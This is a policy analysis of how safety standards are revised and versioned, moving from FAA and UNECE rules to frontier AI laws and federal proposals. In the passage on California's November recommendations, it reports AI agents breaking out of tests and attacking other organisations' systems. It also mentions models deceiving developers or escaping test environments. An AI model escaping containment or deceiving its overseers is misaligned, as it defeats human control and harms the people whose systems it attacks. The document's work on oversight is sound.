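An older text, preserved in the FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022), let a manufacturer that changed an approved design choose between the rules in its original certificate and the current ones. In 2000 the FAA made the current rules the default. Under section 21.101, the main part of the "changed product rule", the change and every area it affects must meet the rules in effect when the manufacturer applies to make the change.

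The exceptions are broad. According to the eCFR, a manufacturer may use an earlier amendment if the FAA finds that the change is not significant. Even for a significant change, it may do so in areas where the newer amendment would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety. It may never use rules older than those in the original certificate.

A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind its certification. The FAA also considers earlier changes to the design, which makes it harder to avoid the newer rules by splitting a redesign into small steps. The eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* (2026) requires the manufacturer to get a new type certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to check almost everything again. The whole aircraft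 must then meet current rules.

In 2020, after the crashes of the 737 MAX, a modified version of an older design, Congress told the FAA to re-examine this system. Progress has been slow. An international group of regulators made recommendations in September 2022. The FAA set up an advisory committee in April 2024, received 14 recommendations that December and asked for more detail in July 2025, according to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026). The committee delivered its second report on 8 July 2026, and the FAA does not appear to have proposed a rule since. Its only amendment to section 21.101 since 2020, in February 2024, added a reference to new fuel-efficiency standards.

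Much of the second report, the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), concerns definitions, such as what makes a newer requirement "impractical." It also recommends a public comment process for exceptions based on impracticality, which would let outsiders challenge a manufacturer's claims.

The committee also recommends that the FAA consider only the design when judging whether a change is significant, which may weaken the rule. At present, the FAA also considers how much the regulations have changed. Looking only at the design would make decisions more predictable, but it would remove a reason to bring the oldest designs up to date.

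Neither section affects aircraft already in service that nobody wants to modify. For those, the FAA uses airworthiness directives, operating rules such as the one on ADS-B Out, and part 26, a set of safety improvements for existing airliner designs. In 2008, for example, the FAA required airlines to reduce the risk of fuel-tank explosions on many aircraft already in service. A manufacturer can't use the exceptions in section 21.101 to avoid part 26.

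### How UN vehicle regulations number their versions

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts a forum in which governments write common vehicle regulations. When one country approves a type of vehicle, the other countries that apply the same regulation normally have to accept the approval, so they need to know which version of the regulation the vehicle met.

The forum shows this through the kind of amendment it makes. UNECE (2005) circulated a proposal for the forum's drafting guidelines, which the forum has since revised. Under that proposal, a series of amendments changes what a vehicle must achieve, a supplement clarifies a test or permits something new, and a corrigendum corrects the text. Only a new series changes the approval number. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input, an approval number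 that begins with 01 means the vehicle met the 01 series.

| Date | What happens under Regulation 157 |
|---|---|
| 22 January 2021 | The original version takes effect, for speeds up to 60 km/h |
| 4 January 2023 | The 01 series takes effect and allows speeds up to 130 km/h |
| 1 September 2023 | Countries need not accept approvals to the original version first issued after this date |
| 1 September 2027 | Countries need not accept any approvals to the original version |

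The forum issued three supplements between the first two of these dates, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. Countries may still grant approvals to the original version, and must still extend existing ones when a manufacturer makes a modest change. A regulator that keeps old versions in use has to keep updating them. In July 2026, for example, two industry associations proposed the same changes as an eighth supplement to the original version and a seventh to the 01 series (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026)).

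Governments set separate dates for making a regulation compulsory. The European Union applied the UN's cybersecurity regulation to new types of car from 6 July 2022 and to existing types from 7 July 2024, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. From the second date, manufacturers could no longer sell new cars of an existing type that didn't comply, but owners could keep driving cars they already had. For motorcycles, the corresponding dates are 11 December 2027 and 11 June 2029 (IGARR's *EU*, 2025).

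UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), on vehicle cybersecurity, also addresses a requirement that manufacturers cannot meet retroactively. They must develop vehicles under an approved system for managing cyber risks, but some had designed their cars before such systems existed. For cars first approved before July 2024, a manufacturer that could not have followed the system may instead show that it considered cybersecurity adequately during development.

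The manufacturer's certificate for that system lasts at most three years. If it expires, the authority can withdraw approval of the vehicles that depend on it. The manufacturer must therefore keep passing new checks to protect its approvals, even those granted under the old, easier terms.

### Models in training, in use and beyond recall

An AI regulator could hold a model to the requirements in force on the day its developer starts training, much as the FAA uses the application date. The developer could then plan an expensive training run without worrying that the rules would change halfway. But the FAA's five-year period would cover several generations of AI models, so the protection should probably expire after about a year. Otherwise, developers could start runs early just to keep the old rules.

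The public release date would be a poor substitute, because a developer may use a model internally for months first. During that time, someone could steal the weights, or the model could cause harm inside the company. ARI would apply its standards to a covered model regardless of who uses it or where, including internally.

The case for exempting a model from new rules is weaker than for an aircraft if the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can add a filter or tighten monitoring for every user at once, while an airline has to take each plane out of service to modify it. Rules about how to train a model are harder to apply to existing models, since a developer can't remove dangerous biology papers from the training data without training again. For those rules, the regulator could follow the UN's cybersecurity regulation and accept other evidence that the model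 is safe.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't make those copies comply with a later revision or an order to halt the model. The revision could still bind companies that run the model for customers, but not someone who runs it privately. A developer should therefore have to meet the latest revision before it publishes weights, even if it trained the model under an earlier one.

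### What counts as a new or modified model

Developers often change a model after release, so the regulator also needs to know when a change is large enough for newer rules to apply. Existing laws offer little guidance. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires a transparency report before a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but does not define "substantially modified". It does count the compute used for later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) towards its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

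The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original developer does the further training, the guidelines treat the result as the same model. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

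Among the federal proposals, ARI's blueprint mentions "significant fine-tuning" without defining it. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, covers modified copies in its rules on halting a model but doesn't specify which version of a standard an ordinary update must meet.

The amount of compute used to change a model is a poor guide to how much the change affects risk. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and connecting the model to a bank's payment system can add risk without any training. Similarly, Boeing made the 737 MAX much more dangerous by changing one piece of software.

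The FAA's question about assumptions would work better. A model would count as substantially modified if the assumptions behind its last safety assessment no longer held. For example, if the developer had assumed that a person would approve each of the model's actions, letting it act without approval would be a substantial modification even if the weights stayed the same. The regulator should consider the combined effect of successive changes, as the FAA does, and could keep a compute threshold as an additional automatic trigger.

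Someone must also decide which changes qualify. Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer notifies the authority of every modification, and the authority decides whether to update the paperwork, extend the approval or require a new one. Frontier developers may make too many changes for a regulator to judge each one in advance. They could instead log every change, decide for themselves which are minor, and wait for approval only on the rest. Government examiners would check the log. Developers would have an incentive to call their changes minor, so misclassification should carry a penalty.

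### WS-1 under three transition rules

Suppose a developer starts training model M in June 2027, under Revision A of WS-1, and releases it in February 2028. Copying M's full weights off the developer's servers would take 70 days, which satisfies Revision A's minimum of 60. On 1 July 2028 the regulator amends its rule to cite Revision B, which requires 90 days. On 1 November the developer substantially modifies M to create M2 and keeps both in use.

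The regulator could have chosen any of these arrangements:

- **Grandfathering.** A model keeps the revision in force when its training began, unless the developer substantially modifies it.
- **Transition period.** New and substantially modified models must meet Revision B from 1 October 2028, and all others from 1 July 2029.
- **Immediate application.** Every model must meet Revision B from 1 July 2028.

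| Date | Grandfathering | Transition period | Immediate application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2028 | M complies at 70 days | M complies at 70 days | M is in breach until it reaches 90 days |
| 1 November 2028 | M2 needs 90 days, and M can stay at 70 | M2 needs 90 days, and M can stay at 70 | Both need 90 days |
| 1 July 2029 | M can stay at 70 days indefinitely | M now needs 90 days | Both need 90 days |

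Grandfathering makes little sense for this requirement. M2 is a modified copy of M, so a thief who steals the less protected model may get most of the better protected one's capabilities. Grandfathering could also discourage improvements, because a developer might put off a useful safety update if it would bring M under Revision B. The regulator should not count changes that only fix a safety problem as substantial modifications.

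Applying a new version immediately closes the gap fastest but could put a careful developer in breach overnight. To get from 70 days to 90, the developer would have to cut its maximum outgoing traffic by about 22%. It might do that in a week if it had spare capacity. If Revision B also required new key hardware, delivery alone could take months.

A transition period is therefore the best default, with a separate deadline for each requirement based on how long the work takes. The EU's AI Act gave developers of general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 two more years to comply. Two years is too long for weight security, since by then a thief could have used the model and the developer may have replaced it. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the regulator should issue an urgent repair order instead of waiting for the deadline.

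### Whether a revision may lower a requirement

A new revision might also be more lenient than the old one. To stop the backsliding that self-regulation allows, ARI would never let federal standards fall below a level already set. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if safety research justified it and the public kept at least the previous cycle's margin of safety. The regulator could add new types of risk but not drop the original ones, because Congress would list those in the statute.

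In the WS-1 example, the rule requires protection that withstands an attacker for 30 days. Suppose Revision C lowered the traffic limit from 90 days to 45 but added monitoring that stopped any copying within minutes. ARI's rule would allow this change if attackers still failed for 30 days, but it would not let the regulator cut the 30 days to 20.

The main objection to a rule like ARI's is that it would make a regulator's early mistakes permanent. If the FAA had put its original accuracy limit for ADS-B Out into force before taking comments, such a rule might have stopped it from loosening the limit afterwards. Officials who know they can't reverse a standard may also set it too low.

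Separating the level of safety from the method answers part of this objection, but only where someone can measure the level. A team can measure protection against theft by trying to steal a model's weights. Loss of control is much harder to measure, and Khan found no accepted way to do it. If the safety level is defined only as a pass mark on a particular test, nobody can tell whether a new test with a different pass mark is more lenient. ARI's plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which gives legislators a chance to fix mistakes, but nine years is a long time to keep a bad standard in force.

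The FAA has no absolute ban on lowering safety requirements, but it presents its proposed changes to the airliner rules as "maintaining or increasing the level of safety," and courts can require it to justify removing a protection. A stronger presumption against lowering requirements is reasonable for AI because developers will press the regulator hard to relax expensive ones. The statute could forbid lowering a requirement unless the regulator shows, after public comment and with evidence from outside the developers, that the old level did not contribute materially to safety. The FAA already applies nearly the same test when it excuses a modified aircraft from a newer rule.

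## How the frontier AI rules already in force are updated

The main laws on frontier AI contain nothing as specific as WS-1's 60-day traffic limit. The European Union's AI Act sets broad duties and lets developers use a separate code to show they meet those duties. California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them, so companies can change the text that matters most whenever they choose.

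### Europe's broad duties and its code

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk." It presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer trained it with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws.

Article 55 of the act requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and none includes a number that an inspector could check. The evaluations must use protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art," so the duty can become stricter as the science improves without anyone amending the act. But a developer has to guess which tests currently qualify, as it would if a rule cited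 "WS-1" without naming a revision.

The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, published on 10 July 2025, is more detailed than the act, so developers have less to guess. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its safety and security chapter describes how a developer should write a safety framework, assess each risk and protect its model weights. CSIS notes that the deadline for reporting an incident depends on its severity. Each developer still defines the levels of risk it will accept.

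Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that sign can rely on it to show that they meet Article 55, while the others must show the European Commission, the EU's executive, that they comply in some other adequate way. The Code is therefore a means of compliance, like the ASTM standards for small aeroplanes. Most of the leading US developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but Article 55 still applies to both.

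The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. After four months, it is not yet clear how strictly the Commission will judge a developer that departs from the Code.

### How Europe can revise its requirements

Changing the duties in Article 55 takes new EU legislation, but the Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power the legislature has given it. It must first consult experts from the member countries. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

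This works much like tacit acceptance in the shipping treaties and could be faster than most US procedures for changing a rule. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators of capability, which would help if compute became a poor guide to what a model can do.

The procedure for revising the Code is looser. The act requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews "as appropriate," especially as new standards emerge, but sets no interval. It also doesn't specify whether a company that signed the 2025 text is committed to a revised one. If signatories had to sign again, a developer that disliked a stricter version could decline and try to justify its own method of compliance.

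Under the act, the Code is a temporary substitute for a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that a developer that follows it meets the duties it covers, unless there is evidence otherwise. This "presumption of conformity" doesn't extend to a new edition until the Commission lists that edition too. The public may also be entitled to read the standard, given the EU court's 2024 ruling on toy safety standards.

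In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies to write standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by the end of April 2025. They missed that date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for some and August 2028 for others, largely because the standards were not ready. Amendments to the act followed in 2026. The Commission's proposal left the duties in Article 55 in place, but standards for frontier AI could also be late, because the tests are less mature.

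If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Commission can write common specifications itself. A developer that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. A developer may also use a different solution if it can show that it is at least equivalent. The Commission must withdraw the specifications once it lists a suitable harmonised standard. FERC has no comparable power when the electricity industry votes down a standard.

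### California lets each developer write its own text

The main duties in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework covering ten topics, including how they decide that a model's capabilities are dangerous, when they use outside testers and how they secure unreleased model weights. The law does not prescribe an answer on any of the ten topics. A developer must describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards, but it could apparently comply by explaining why it follows very few.

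A large developer that breaks its own framework can still face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. In effect, SB 53 dynamically references a document written by the company it binds. The *Carter Coal* objection hardly applies, because each developer binds only itself. The risk is that a developer will relax its framework when a safeguard becomes expensive.

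A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every model's ability to help with biological weapons before release. On 1 March the developer drops the promise, on 2 March it releases an untested model, and on 31 March it publishes the revised framework with its reasons. The statute doesn't specify which version was binding on 2 March. The Attorney General could argue that the public was entitled to rely on the published text, and the developer could argue that it followed the framework as it stood that day. Legislators could settle this by adding one sentence saying that a change takes effect only after publication.

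Each framework must also explain how the developer decides when a model is "substantially modified," so two companies could make the same change to similar models and only one might have to publish a new transparency report.

This freedom has some checks. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, and critics can challenge the justification it publishes. But these checks address honesty more than safety. ARI points out that laws of this kind do not guarantee that a framework is adequate. A developer could comply by openly adopting a weak framework and following it.

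### Who can update SB 53's definitions

The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether a company could tell in advance that the law covers it, and whether outsiders could verify this. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes.

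These are only recommendations to the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by rulemaking, according to a July analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Legislators removed that power, which kept them in control of who is covered but made updates slower. If the department recommends a lower compute threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature agrees that year, the change would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. So far the threshold has not changed.

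SB 53 gives the state more flexibility on incident reports. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The office may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting requirements. A developer can then choose to meet California's reporting rules by following the federal document, but it breaks California law if it makes that choice and doesn't follow the document.

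Federal guidance could thus become binding on that developer, even though the federal agency issued it as advice. The office must revoke the designation if the document no longer qualifies, and to do this reliably it would have to check every federal revision. Designating a specific dated version of each document would be safer, because a weaker version couldn't then take effect in California before anyone in the state had read it.

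### New York and Illinois

New York has already amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, because she thought it lacked "adequate specificity," as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

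The amendments to New York's RAISE Act brought it closer to California's SB 53. The two laws now have the same requirements for frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. As under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework and decides when to revise it.

The main difference is that New York has a regulator with the power to make rules. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will administer the act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes a provision that lets the department consider "additional reporting or publication requirements." The department could probably use this to make developers publish more about how they test for a particular danger, but it is much less clear that it could require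 them to use a certain test or reach a certain score. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office can also approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. Unlike the other two laws, it requires large developers to have an independent third party audit them. Legislators in California and New York considered similar requirements but removed them before the final versions.

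Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the California, New York and Illinois laws with a draft federal bill, describes New York's rulemaking power and California's annual recommendations but mentions no equivalent in Illinois. It also notes that Illinois's SB 315 does not set up a system for licensing auditors. Without a state standard, an auditor can check whether a developer follows its own framework but has no official minimum for judging the framework itself.

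### California's new rules for auditors

California began to regulate auditors in September 2026 with SB 813, which requires the Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organisations, private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for choosing these organisations and procedures for suspending them. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

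The agency must also review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology and professional practice change. The act's final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets no interval for these reviews and does not require the agency to number its criteria or keep old versions online. The agency should do both, because a court that examines an audit years later will need to know which criteria the auditor had to meet.

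These criteria govern the auditors, not their tests for AI models. Each organisation proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies, and sends the state a summary once a year. This resembles the competition between verifiers that Ball and Fathom favour, but with much weaker incentives. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and those that do get no immunity from lawsuits, since a court may treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive. An organisation could change a test shortly after sending its annual summary, and the state might not find out for almost a year.

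A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from 1 January 2029, bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law. The agency may adopt regulations to implement it. The legislature weakened the bill's conflict-of-interest rule before passing it, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could give a developer a favourable audit and apply for a job there as soon as it ends.

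Governor Newsom shortened the timetable in an executive order on 18 September. The agency must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months sooner than before, and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Only the legislature can make these audits compulsory.

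Most of the other AI laws California passed that autumn have little to do with frontier safety. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* lists, among others, child-safety audits of chatbots and limits on automated decisions about employees.

### The governor's November recommendations

The September order also asked state agencies for stronger proposals. They responded with a report dated 16 November, which Newsom released two days later. If the legislature adopts the report's recommendations, California will move from requiring developers to follow their own rules to setting minimum standards for all of them.

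The state would write baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed verification organisations would turn these into test procedures, assess each large developer continuously and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials might assign the auditors instead of letting companies choose them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

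Under the proposal, two verifiers could turn the same state standard into tests of different difficulty. The state could prevent this by approving a specific edition of each test procedure before a developer relies on it. The state's standards would also refer to national and international ones. If the law cited the "latest version" of those standards, as Colorado's does, outside bodies could change what California requires by revising them.

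Other recommendations in the report would fill gaps in SB 53. Most incidents now count as critical only if they cause death, injury or a catastrophe, so a harmless escape from a test environment may not qualify unless the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the recommendations, developers would have to report any loss of control, and the usual deadline would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

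Officials could also order a developer to shut down a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. In June 2026 CSIS concluded that support for mandatory shutdown mechanisms had faded since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Five months later Newsom was promoting such mechanisms, after AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations' systems.

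After each shutdown, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance. Revising guidance after an incident makes sense because the evidence is fresh and there is pressure to act. But guidance is not binding, so the law should also require the state to decide, by a fixed date, whether the binding standard needs to change.

### A limit on computing power for automated research

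The most unusual recommendation, on recursive self-improvement, is that developers report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much they use for AI systems that do AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and strongly supports the cap, warns that the law must define AI research so that companies can't evade it by relabelling their work. Lawmakers would have to decide, for example, whether an experiment counts if an AI system designed it but a person pressed the button to start it.

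Leaving the percentage to an agency makes sense because nobody yet knows the right number. But a fixed percentage can go out of date as developers add chips. Under a 20% cap, a developer with 100,000 chips may use 20,000 of them for automated research. If it doubles its stock, it may use 40,000, and better algorithms could let each chip accomplish more. The state would need to review the cap whenever developers expanded, and might do better to limit total computing power as well as the share.

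None of the recommendations is law as of 5 December, and the legislature does not return until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has welcomed the report, but Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention the cap when he listed the parts he liked. State Senator Josh Becker has separately announced a bill that would require large developers to devote a set share of their research to safety, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026).

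An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin worries that AI systems could be doing nearly all the work of building their successors by the summer of 2027. That forecast is uncertain, but if it is roughly right, the ordinary timetable would be too slow for this rule.

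### Federal control without a published standard

At the federal level, the main instrument is Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, which sets up a voluntary framework for developers to let the government test their models for national security and cybersecurity risks before release. In April, Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model because it could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities, and the White House then considered a stronger approach. CSIS reports that one senior official spoke of models being "released in the wild after they've been proven safe," but the final order does not require such proof. CAISI also has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

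ARI complains that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria, which suggests that the arrangement is less voluntary in practice. ARI is promoting its own plan, so it has a reason to emphasise the present system's faults. But in June, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, which shows that the government can stop a model without first publishing a standard that the model has failed.

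If officials hold back releases in this way, a developer can't tell what it must fix, and its competitors can't tell whether officials treat everyone alike. The criteria might have changed between models without outsiders noticing. Nobody can comment on a proposed revision, because the criteria aren't written down.

Although some test questions have to stay secret, the government could publish what each test measures, what result would delay a release, and the number and date of the version in use. It could then tell a developer that its model had failed version 3 of a named test, and anyone could see when version 4 replaced it.

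### How the rules compare

| Rules | What binds | How technical | Who can revise it | Revised yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duties to evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents and secure models | Broad duties, with a numerical compute threshold for coverage | The EU legislature, or the Commission by delegated act for the threshold | The EU amended the act in 2026, after a proposal to delay duties for high-risk systems |
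| EU Code of Practice | Nothing by itself, but signatories can use it to show compliance | Fairly detailed, though developers define acceptable risk | The AI Office facilitates reviews, with no interval set in the act | The original text dates from July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | The developer's own framework, plus reporting duties | As technical as the developer chooses | The developer for its framework, and the legislature for the law | Developers can revise at any time. The first state recommendations on definitions are due by 1 January 2027 |
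| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, from 1 January 2027 | As technical as the developer chooses | The developer for its framework, the legislature for the law, and the Department of Financial Services for regulations | The legislature amended it in March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's own framework, plus independent audits | As technical as the developer chooses | The developer for its framework, and the legislature for the law | The law itself dates from 2026 |
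| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Duties for auditors, but no duty for developers to hire one | Verification organisations propose their own tests | The Government Operations Agency for the criteria, and each organisation for its tests | The first criteria are due by 1 May 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, since testing is voluntary | No published standard that a model must pass | The president, without public comment | Outsiders can't tell whether the criteria for holding back a release have changed |

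## How proposed US federal laws would set and revise safety standards

Congress could replace the administration's unpublished criteria with standards that a regulator writes and updates in public. Members of Congress, campaigners and AI companies have all proposed laws on frontier AI. They disagree about who should write the standards, whether the standards should be binding and who should check compliance. ARI's August 2026 blueprint gives the most detail on how the standards would change.

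### ARI's review cycle

Under ARI's plan, each covered developer would file its safety framework with a federal regulator, which would publish all the frameworks in one catalogue. Each framework would cover five risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and AI that acts outside human control. For each risk, the developer would explain how it tests its models, what results would prompt it to respond and when it would notify the government.

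After the first round of filings, the regulator would review its minimum standards on a fixed cycle. It would use published research, CAISI's technical analysis and the combined findings of the government's examiners. The examiners' findings are probably the most useful evidence, because examiners see what developers do. For example, if they found that four developers switch off a model's safeguards before testing whether it can help with biological weapons, while a fifth tests only the finished product, the regulator could require all developers to test without safeguards in the next edition of the standards.

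The blueprint does not specify the length of the cycle. An annual cycle would be hard to sustain, since even a well-staffed regulator might need 13 months for an ordinary revision. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability could fall about 200-fold over a three-year cycle. A statute could cap the cycle at two years and let the regulator revise any single standard sooner.

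The blueprint also doesn't mention public comment on the standards. The Administrative Procedure Act would normally require it for binding rules, so a drafter who wants faster updates for some standards would need to write an exception into the statute.

The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and GAO would review each part before then. With a two-year cycle, the regulator could complete about four reviews in that time, which should be enough to show whether the process works. However, a divided Congress could let the standards lapse without deciding that they were unnecessary.

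### Quarterly reports on automated research

A fixed cycle works only if AI doesn't change too much between editions. ARI thinks automated research could make AI change too much for this to work, so developers would have to report on their automated research every quarter. They would also have four business days to report any major change they discovered between reports. ARI adapted this arrangement from the reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

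The reports would rely mainly on figures that an examiner can check, including the share of computing power that AI systems use to work on their own and the share of the systems' output that a person examines. Developers would also report whether human supervisors have enough time and information to assess that output, and whether they can step in before anyone builds on it.

If AI systems working alone used 20% of a developer's research computing in April and 50% in May, the developer would have to report the jump within days, and the regulator could then send examiners. ARI would not let the regulator penalise a developer solely for a truthful report, which gives developers less reason to hide bad news. The public would see summaries covering only the work on safety, evaluation and oversight, plus an annual report combining the developers' figures.

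However, examiners would use what they learned from such a report in the next scheduled review of the standards instead of starting one early. If research automation increased sharply a month after a review, the new edition could be out of date for most of the time it was in force. The government could issue an emergency order if the danger became severe and imminent, but acting earlier would be better. A statute should let a report of a major change trigger an early review of the standards that the change affects.

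A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how capable AI systems are of developing later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This tracking could give a future regulator a baseline even if Congress takes longer to agree on binding standards.

### The FRONTIER Act's rules for frameworks

Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November but had still not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The details below therefore come from H.R. 9925, the version she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July.

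The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days, using notice and comment, and to review those requirements at least once a year. The 180-day deadline is optimistic, and developers would have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment even if the requirements weren't ready.

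Assessments of this power differ. Rep. Trahan's office calls it "narrow" in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Charlie Bullock, quoted by thezvi, calls the bill's rulemaking provisions "very strong" in comparison with Anthropic's draft. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards.

Separating requirements for a framework from requirements for a model makes the descriptions easier to reconcile. The July text clearly lets the Under Secretary require every framework to state how long the developer's security could withstand an attacker. It is much less clear that the Under Secretary could require that time to be at least 30 days. If Congress wants the regulator to set minimum levels of safety, it should say so, because a developer would probably challenge any attempt to infer that power from the word "minimum."

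The July text handles modified models better than most existing laws. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in a model's deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, such as publishing the weights or adding a feature. This definition resembles the FAA's test of whether a change invalidates the assumptions behind an approval, and it does not depend on how much compute the developer used. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria.

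The bill's coverage thresholds are a more serious problem. The Under Secretary would review them at least every two years but could only raise them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which would usually be a reason to lower the compute threshold. That threshold is again 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so only Congress could extend the definition to most of the Claude models released in 2026.

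### How verifiers would judge adequacy

Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the previous three years would have to hire a licensed verifier to decide whether their safety measures are adequate. Developers below that level but with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need only an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks.

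To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan listing its tests and methods and explaining how it would keep those tests up to date and make developers correct problems. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete, or if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

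The verifiers' plans would therefore serve much of the purpose that standards serve in aviation. The threat of losing a licence would push verifiers to update their tests without waiting for a new rule. But each verifier could have a different plan. The section on licensing does not require the government to publish the plans or number their versions, so developers and the public might not know when a test had changed.

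All verifiers would apply the same general test, under which a developer's safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard is vague enough that two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions.

In an invented example, two verifiers agree that a model will bring $500 billion in benefits and has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. One verifier considers a cyberattack that does $100 billion in damage, which gives an expected loss of $100 million, so the model passes easily. The other considers a pandemic that kills 100 million people and values each life at $10 million, which gives an expected loss of $1 trillion, so the model fails.

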